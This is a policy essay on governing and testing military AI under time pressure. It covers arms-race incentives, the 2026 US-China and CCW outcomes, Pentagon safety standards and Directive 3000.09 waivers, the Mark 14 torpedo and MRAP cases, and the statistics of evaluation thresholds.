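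Safety rules that don't limit speed reduce the risk much less. If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk to 54%, while the common rule lowers it to 4%. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not forecasts, and militaries differ from labs. But the same reasoning applies to militaries, because one with a safer system still gains by fielding it before its opponent does.

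*Verified mutual limits* address that incentive most directly. Each side accepts a restriction, such as no autonomous attacks on cities, and can check that the other complies. Checking is the hard part. Players in the game see every move their rival makes, yet a single Unsafe move can still win the prize. Scharre notes that AI systems are harder to count than ships or missiles. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting that its owner could change after inspectors leave. Limits on things that inspectors can see, such as where a force keeps a weapon, look more realistic.

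*Incident channels* are direct lines for reporting accidents. They can reduce the harm if a system fails, though they do not stop an opponent from fielding it. If an autonomous boat fires by mistake, its owner can explain before the other side retaliates. This works only if the other side believes the explanation, and an aggressor could use the same channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an error. In September 2026 the United States announced such a channel with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

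*Shared testing norms* demand less, because armies want weapons that work. Scharre suggests that states should tell each other how they test, and spend visibly on testing to show they are serious. An official who believes the opponent also tests its systems has less reason to skip a month of tests. States should probably share methods more than results, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader who can see that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. The weakness of testing norms, as with Gan's safety rules, is that they do not change the reward for being first.

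Companies could also make losing less painful by pledging that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes, an arrangement Bova and colleagues study. If the pledge covers half the profits, and companies regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5 without the pledge. Countries at war over territory or survival have much less to share.

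### The agreements of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

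The word "major" could exclude air defence, small drones and automatic responses to cyberattacks, the tasks where speed makes human control hardest. "Involved" is vague too, since the soldiers at Patriot's consoles were involved in its mistakes. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. It therefore creates no legal duty and gives neither side a way to check on the other. At most, officials in both countries can cite it when they argue against automating a particular decision.

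The UN's decision on autonomous weapons, which was up to the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, came a day later in Geneva. Peru's ambassador had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

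But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that after Russia objected through an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

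The decision sets up more talks but places no new limit on any weapon. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one in a forum that doesn't require consensus, but it would bind only the states that joined. If Austria signed such a treaty and Russia did not, it would be no safer for Ukraine to decline autonomous weapons.

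## Military safety standards and their waivers

Because no treaty limits these weapons on both sides, armed forces control them mainly through their own rules. Most American rules set out how to grade a system's dangers and which official must sign before troops use it. They seldom forbid a system. This makes them easier to keep in wartime than a ban would be, since an official in a hurry can sign instead of breaking the rule, but that official may also sign without weighing the risk.

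### How MIL-STD-882 grades a hazard

Under MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's system-safety standard, engineers list a system's hazards and rate the severity and probability of each. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or destroy at least $10 million of property. A critical hazard could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A marginal hazard could cost someone a day's work, and anything less is negligible. The percentages in the table are sample values from the standard's appendix, and a programme may set its own.

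| Chance over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

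Engineers then try to lower the risk with the most reliable methods they can. The best method is to remove the hazard from the design. If they can't, they change the design to reduce the risk, add safety devices or add warnings. Training and written procedures come last. The lessons the Army gave Patriot operators after 2003 belong to this last group.

The table does not prohibit use at any risk level, but a named official must accept whatever risk remains before the system endangers anyone. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree.

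The grades are crude. A hazard that could kill one mechanic and one that could destroy an airliner with 290 people aboard are both graded "catastrophic", and "remote" covers probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

Software is hard to place in the table because engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from past breakdowns, as they can for a brake or a valve, so they also classify it by how much control it has. If software could kill someone before anyone has time to intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they do not finish this work, the programme must either pay to complete it or ask the top acquisition official to accept a high risk.

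Missing evidence counts against the system. This rule is valuable when people are rushing, but it is harder to apply to a neural network, whose behaviour depends more on millions of learned numbers than on code an engineer can read.

### One hazard in peacetime and in war

Suppose an air base wants a gun that uses image recognition to find and shoot small drones by itself. It might mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone and kill the crew. If 4,000 friendly flights pass within range over the gun's 20-year life, and the gun would fire on one in 200,000, the chance of a shootdown is 2%. The hazard is therefore rated "catastrophic" in severity and "probable" in likelihood, which makes the risk high.

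In peacetime, engineers might spend eight months adding a device that physically stops the gun from firing into the helicopters' corridor. If the device cuts the error rate to one in 10 million, the chance falls to 0.04%, which counts as "remote", and the risk drops to "serious". The program executive officer signs to accept the risk, the users agree, and the gun goes into service.

Now suppose drones are already attacking the base and its commander makes an urgent request for the gun. It arrives without the device, and 40 friendly flights pass it each day. Over six months, that is 7,200 flights and a 3.6% chance of a shootdown. The urgency does not change the risk level, which is still high, so the decision moves up to the service's top acquisition official.

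That official has to consider the harm from declining, which the table leaves out. If each helicopter carries four people, the expected loss is about 0.14 deaths in six months. If drones would otherwise kill five people at the base in that time, and the gun would save most of them, the official should probably sign.

A good acceptance would come with conditions, for example that flight controllers warn the gun's crew before each departure, so that the crew can switch the gun to manual, and that engineers fit the device later. The acceptance should also expire, because if the gun stayed in use for 20 years at the wartime rate of flights, the base should expect to lose more than one helicopter.

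This arithmetic depends on the figure of one in 200,000. Testers would need about 600,000 flights without an error to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse. No urgent programme can fly that many, so the official has to rely on simulation, limits such as the corridor, and early experience in service.

A 2002 American law on rapid acquisition required an operational assessment and a report of any deficiencies to the official who decides on deployment, but it ruled out any procedure that would make a deficiency the determining factor in that decision. The Pentagon's urgent procedure also requires a decision, about a year after fielding, on whether to drop the equipment, keep it for the current conflict or make it a permanent programme. That is a natural time to finish skipped tests, though somebody would have to insist on it.

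Officials must also feel free to refuse. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memorandum on drones that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" (reproduced in Graves, *SECDEF Signs Drone Dominance Directive*). In October 2026 a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said that it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). An official who hears both statements may think that refusing would hurt their career more than signing, although neither statement changes MIL-STD-882.

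### Extra signatures for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires further approval for autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so before fielding.

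Before development, these officials check that the design lets commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment", keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they check that tests and training have confirmed this. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, change substantially.

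Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of its directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Many people had thought it did. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) recounts that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 original the world's first moratorium on such weapons, while some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a barrier to developing them. The directive requires only signatures, but it can still stop a weapon if nobody wants to ask for them.

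The directive's requirement for human judgement means that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under it one "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Armed forces have a practical reason to want the looser rule, because autonomous weapons could keep working where an enemy has jammed communications (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

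The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This definition explicitly excludes avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive gives no number for "acceptable". The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

#### Testing and the exemption for fast defence

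Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, whatever procedure the Pentagon uses to buy it. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. After the initial operational tests, further changes require enough testing to show that critical safety features still work.

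The main exemption from senior review covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and it may select only objects as targets, not people. A Phalanx on a warship fits this description. Exempt weapons must still pass the required tests before they are used.

The exemption is sensible, but it depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. In both of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003, the crews intended to stop a missile. Three senior officials reviewing the system might have asked how often friendly aircraft would fly nearby. An exempt weapon reaches the troops without that question being asked unless someone raises it during ordinary acquisition.

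#### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of urgent military need, any of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them. A weapon with a waiver must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

When the senior review is waived, no senior official verifies that the tests were adequate, and the service that wants the weapon may be left to judge its own work. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". The criticism of the missing check is fair, but the waiver is narrow and therefore less drastic than that phrase suggests.

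It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense reported that by 2023 the Pentagon was telling campaigners it could not comment on specific weapons, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that it still said little. The review may have been strict, lax or almost unused. Congress has drafted a partial remedy, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which sets out a duty to give notice of waivers.

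### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing senior review as current. Some changes may be secret, because the order also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

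The order doesn't specify whether to keep, shorten or abolish the senior review. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit a broader policy that calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Pentagon could cite this text to justify either speeding up the review or strengthening it.

Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allies and partners if it did. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That insistence would protect the troops who use the weapons more than it would protect civilians.

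Clarifying which weapons need the senior review would be useful. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen, do not need it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose. A loose definition of "specific target groups" would let the military field such a swarm without the senior review or a waiver.

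The directive also leaves out cyber tools and software that is not part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring far more AI under the directive and require far more reviews, so the Pentagon would need more reviewers or would face more requests for waivers.

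Congress could remove some of the Pentagon's freedom to rewrite the rules. A Senate committee's draft defence law would make the existing review a legal requirement, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a central database of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Records of near misses would be especially useful for urgent purchases, because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

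### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo shows the risk of leaving a weapon's testing to wartime. The Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, developed the torpedo in the 1930s. It carried a secret magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, where the blast does most damage. In 1926 the Navy fired two live torpedoes with an early version of this exploder at an old submarine, and only one exploded. Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each and target ships were scarce, so the Navy went to war without ever firing a live version of the finished weapon at a ship.

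After the United States entered the war in December 1941, submarine captains reported torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded early or hit without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia. The holes in the net showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep, partly because the Navy's torpedo station at Newport had tested them with practice heads lighter than the real warhead.

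Once crews corrected the depth, the faults in the magnetic exploder became clearer. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disable it, which left them with the contact exploder. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker and fired carefully aimed torpedoes into its side, none of which exploded. The Navy then tested torpedoes by firing some at cliffs in Hawaii and dropping others from a crane. It found that a square hit usually disabled the firing pin, while a glancing hit often set off the exploder, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Submarines began to receive better pins in the autumn of 1943, nearly two years into the war.

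Each fault made the others harder to detect. If three independent faults each ruin half of all shots, only one shot in eight works. After engineers repair one fault, one in four works, but a captain who still sees three-quarters of the shots fail may conclude that the repair did nothing.

The Navy had a decade of peace in which to test the torpedo, and the fishing-net test took only a few days in the middle of the war. The Navy could hardly have kept its submarines in port for two years, but it could have run such tests alongside the patrols, and the urgent need for torpedoes was a reason to run them at once.

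### The mine-resistant vehicles

Roadside bombs were the leading cause of death among American troops in Iraq. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), whose V-shaped hulls deflect a blast from below. The Marine Corps chose to buy Humvees with more armour instead, though their flat undersides gave less protection against buried bombs. The Pentagon awarded MRAP contracts to nine companies only in January 2007. That May, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's most important purchase.

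The Pentagon then ordered vehicles and had them built while testing was still under way, accepting that it might pay for some it could not use. Testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland set off explosives against sample vehicles to see whether occupants would survive. The Pentagon cancelled one company's order after poor test results. Much of the reliability and maintenance testing came later. About 1,500 vehicles had reached the war zone by the end of 2007, and by mid-2009 the Pentagon had ordered more than 16,000 for about $22.7 billion.

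The haste caused problems. The vehicles were tall and heavy, and some soldiers died in rollovers. They were also too cumbersome for many Afghan roads, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter version in 2009. Pentagon leaders credited MRAPs with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in 2012, arguing that the vehicles protected troops little better than cheaper ones with medium armour. The programme clearly delivered blast-tested vehicles quickly, but whether it was worth the money is less certain.

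#### Why the vehicles did better than the torpedo

The Pentagon kept the most important test, an explosion under a vehicle, and postponed others. Newport ran many tests of the Mark 14 torpedo but left out the essential one, a live shot at a ship. The choice of tests explains the difference in results better than speed does, since the torpedo had the longer development. An urgent programme can therefore safely drop much of its testing if it first identifies the failure that would defeat its purpose and tests for that.

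Armies in southern Africa had used V-shaped hulls for decades, so testers had a good idea of how the vehicles might fail. The torpedo's magnetic exploder was new, and secrecy kept outsiders from examining it. With nine suppliers, the Pentagon could reject a bad vehicle and still have others to buy, while the Navy had few other torpedoes. The bureau that had developed the Mark 14 also judged complaints about it.

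Many military AI systems are more like the torpedo than like vehicle armour. A failure in a vehicle's armour is obvious, but nobody may find out that targeting software missed a launcher or marked the wrong building. Faults in the sensor, the model and the display can also hide one another, as the torpedo's did, so testing each part alone will not find them all. Someone has to test the whole system against targets whose identity is already known.

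A company can send out a correction to an AI system in hours, whereas the Navy had to machine new firing pins and the Pentagon had to ship vehicles weighing many tons. That speed makes it more reasonable to field an imperfect AI system early, as long as troops report failures and someone outside the programme takes the reports seriously.

### What urgency cannot remove

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes needless suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers without also striking civilians. The rule makes no exception for emergencies, so a state may do this review quickly but may not skip it.

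The United States never ratified the protocol but, as Wood and Hamilton explain, it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and another Pentagon directive now requires these reviews. Because the requirement is a policy rather than a treaty obligation, a defense secretary could change or abolish it. Abolishing it would not make an unlawful weapon lawful. American forces would still be bound by other treaties and customary law, including the duty to take precautions in each attack.

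The legal review is undemanding in some respects. States review their own weapons, usually in secret, and the protocol sets no procedure. A weapon can pass because it has some lawful use, even if it would be unlawful in a crowded city. Reviewers may therefore approve an autonomous drone for open desert and leave commanders to decide whether the law permits its use elsewhere.

Legal review of AI weapons also depends on testing. A lawyer can judge what kind of wound a bullet causes from its design, but judging whether a drone can tell soldiers from civilians requires its error rates in conditions like those of the planned use. Without tests that measure those rates, lawyers have little to review, even if they complete every form. Urgent buyers who want a meaningful legal review therefore cannot skip these tests, even if a waiver allows it.

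### Reviews of software that changes every week

A review of a torpedo remains valid while the torpedo stays the same, but engineers may retrain an AI model every week on new battlefield data. If a full review takes six weeks, troops must use either a version six weeks old or a newer one that nobody has reviewed. The old version can be dangerous too, because the enemy may have since changed its camouflage or jamming.

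Wood and Hamilton argue that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than producing its next version, however efficient the bureaucracy becomes. Small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. They add that if reviewers find a defect only at the end, the company has to redo every version it has since built on the faulty one.

They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would help at the company's discretion and have no oversight power. This could catch problems early, such as the awkward division of work between operator and machine that troubled Patriot. But a company could ignore advice that threatened a deadline, and advisers who had helped shape a system might find it hard to see its faults, a problem the Mark 14 had when its judges were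 too close to the design. The advisers would therefore be useful alongside an independent review, not in place of one.

The 2023 directive allows a quicker approach. An approved weapon needs a new senior review only if it changes substantially, so senior officials could approve a set of limits instead of a single version. For example, they might allow a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a marked area of open country. Engineers could then retrain the model every week, as long as each version passed automated tests overnight and stayed within those limits. A version meant for towns, or for attacking people, would need a new senior review.

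The approach depends on judging a change by its effects, because a small adjustment to the data may matter more than a large rewrite of the code. Automated tests mainly find failures somebody has thought of, and an enemy will look for the others. Part of each week's test should therefore use scenes the developers have not seen, including recent attempts by the enemy to deceive the system.

Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy on AI may be outdated within six months, which is sooner than the yearly review of the directive that the president ordered. This is a reason to put durable principles in the directive, such as who may approve a change of target, and leave technical test methods to guidance that officials can revise more often. Individual versions of an AI system still need checking. A unit that keeps the last approved version installed can return to it within minutes, without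 a waiver, if a new one misbehaves.

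## Evaluation thresholds when the delivery date is fixed

An evaluation threshold normally fixes the quality a system must reach and allows the delivery date to change. When leaders fix the date instead, officials have to accept a worse system, accept weaker evidence that the system is good, or let it do less at first. Weaker evidence is the easiest of these to overlook, because the threshold can remain officially in place even though nobody has shown that the system meets it.

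### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set such a date in its AI strategy of 9 January. Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. Future purchases of models will depend heavily on this. The rule requires only the ability to deploy, so an official could still hold back a bad model.

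The rest of the strategy makes that harder. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Staff must weigh risks "as if we were at war" and prefer "imperfect alignment" to delay. That may be right for software that detects missiles, but a war adds much less to the harm of waiting for a better payroll assistant.

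The strategy also determines what officials measure. The CDAO must report each month on how fast the main projects deploy AI, and must track how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Those last figures will largely decide future funding. The strategy does not require error rates, and the only model benchmark it orders is for "objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological tuning. An office that skips a test improves its speed figures immediately, but the resulting errors may not show up in the mission figures until much later, and may go unnoticed.

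The board cannot waive the law on operational testing of major weapons, but most rules for testing AI models are only policy. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a Pentagon manual that requires the government to test a model on data the contractor did not use to train it, and the board could presumably waive even that requirement.

### What the June memorandum added

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) gives testing more weight, making "assurance" one of its four pillars alongside rapid adoption. Agencies must test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. No finite test can show that a system never fails, so testers also need an acceptable failure rate, which the memorandum does not specify.

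The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. A joint strategy for managing AI risk was due the same day. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The 30-day deployment rule comes from the January strategy. NSPM-11 sets no number of days, although Kane and Chaudhry describe it as requiring deployment within a month. Under the two documents together, a model released on 5 June should have been ready for use by 5 July, three months before the methods for testing it were due to reach reviewers. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work and directs no money to it. The memorandum does name the officials who must write the test methods, but applying those methods to every new model is a much larger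 job.

Congress has tried to fill part of the gap. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Many speed up adoption, while others require standards. The act provides for a protected environment for trying out AI, a team to assess models and a committee to oversee AI policy. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that none of the three existed, although the deadlines had passed. Courtney notes that the team's framework for assessing models would not arrive until June 2027 even if it were on schedule.

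### How many trials a threshold takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives

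p ≈ 3/n.

If testers see one failure, they need more trials to reach the same conclusion.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If pressure from an adversary raises the tolerable failure rate from 1% to 10%, the test shrinks from about 300 trials without a failure to about 30. Such pressure alone never justifies running zero trials, because without any trials testers cannot rule out even a 50% failure rate.

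Even the shorter test may require many trials. The break-even rate in the earlier example covered a year, and troops may use a system many times a year. If they use it 100 times a year, and a failure does the same harm each time, a yearly limit of 10% allows a failure rate of only about 0.1% per use. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate that low, and about 30,000 for a yearly limit of 1%.

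Requiring a test with no failures also often rejects good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit of 1%, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. One that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. If testers run 473 trials and allow one failure, the chances of passing rise to 32% and 92%. Under a deadline, officials may be tempted to explain away a single failure that would block approval. They can avoid arguing over whether it counts by deciding before the test how many failures to allow.

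A deadline limits the number of trials. A team that runs r trials a day for T days can, at best, show a failure rate below 3/(rT). An exercise with soldiers and live drones might allow two trials a day, or 60 in 30 days, so at best it could show a failure rate below 5%. Showing a rate below 1% would take 150 days, or five such exercises run at once for 30 days. A team could test image-reading software on thousands of stored images in a night, provided somebody had already established what each image shows, so a 30-day deadline would leave ample time for a strict test.

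### Why 300 trials may be worth 30

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use. Trials of a general-purpose model rarely satisfy either condition.

Testers might write 30 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing names and places. If the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 300 trials contain no more information than 30, and a clean run shows only that the failure rate is below 10%. More generally, if trials come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth roughly

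n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials are worth about 55, which supports a limit of about 5.5%.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case the trials partly measure its memory. The manual's rule about separate test data is meant to prevent this, but testers cannot easily apply it if the supplier keeps its training data secret. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent to a GAO survey complained that suppliers' models lacked this kind of transparency.

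General-purpose models also do many jobs. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over 20 tasks, each task gets 15, enough to show a failure rate below about 20%. A good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models make things up. On this benchmark, frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of questions about things that do not exist. These figures go out of date with each new model, but their wide range is a reason to test each model on the specific task it will be used for.

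In war, the enemy chooses some of the cases an AI system faces. If one image in 1,000 contains a pattern that fools the model, the flaw will probably seem negligible in random testing. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. Courtney warns that the Pentagon's operational tests do not formally require testers to attack an AI system in this way, so a system could perform well in ordinary trials and still be easy to deceive. More random trials would do little to fix this. Testers have to search for weaknesses deliberately, and they can never be sure they have found them all.

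The people who use a model also affect its results. In a DARPA programme on AI for air combat, test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this problem.

### Who would run the tests

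More testers can make up for fewer days of testing, but the Pentagon has cut the staff who oversee its tests. Military Times, citing a GAO audit, reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025.

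The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff who assess individual programmes said they had been given more of them, sometimes in fields they did not know. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These staff have an interest in a larger office. GAO identified a risk without confirming a case, though an office that loses its specialists is also less likely to find such cases.

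In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. The cuts only partly explain this, because the fast track also lies outside the office's formal mandate. But the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes. Its staff now fear that the military services will choose the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of fast-track programmes.

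The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which works on making military AI safe and trustworthy, is even smaller. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials at four military organisations struggled with problems they thought the council could have helped with.

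GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a 2022 plan that divided the Responsible AI effort into 64 tasks. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of them, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The tasks cover training, policy and tools as well as testing, so the count is evidence of slow progress on the plan but little evidence of how safe any one system is.

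GAO surveyed ten military organisations about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified any operational risks. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so the January strategy cannot have caused these gaps. The gaps still matter for the strategy, because an organisation that tests less before deployment has to monitor more closely afterwards.

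The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. GAO found no deadline for either, whereas the deadline for new models is 30 days.

### Dates that slipped anyway

The January strategy gave seven leading projects, from drone swarms to AI agents for office work, six months to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed this July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Some demonstrations may have taken place in secret. If the demonstrations were delayed, the projects had more time for testing, but only those with testers and test data ready could use it.

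Security certification is slow enough that performance tests can run during it without adding delay, but it is also an obstacle to the 30-day rule. Courtney writes that the military services routinely take three to six months, or longer, to complete it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported completing it in under six months.

This could change quickly. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Courtney suggests that the Pentagon could certify the security of such a platform as a whole instead of each model on it. If it did, performance tests would again add to the wait.

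### The case for the deadline

Old models make mistakes too, and a better one can save lives from the day it arrives. Suppose analysts use a model on 1,000 images a day. The old model misreads 4% of them and the new one 2%, so each day of delay adds 20 errors and a ten-day test adds 200. Suppose also that the new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, which the test would reveal. The fault would raise its error rate to 10%, causing 60 more errors a day than the old model makes.

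Deploying at once then avoids an average of 180 errors (90% of 200), but adds an average of six a day (10% of 60) until users notice the fault. Deploying at once is better if they would notice within 30 days. Otherwise, testing first is better.

Hegseth's strategy relies on finding faults quickly by putting AI in operators' hands and collecting feedback "within days not years". This is reasonable where users can see mistakes. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, whereas several hundred thousand staff might come across it on the first day. Someone who asks a model to summarise a familiar document will often spot an error. Errors in targeting software are much harder to see, so a fault there could last far longer than 30 days.

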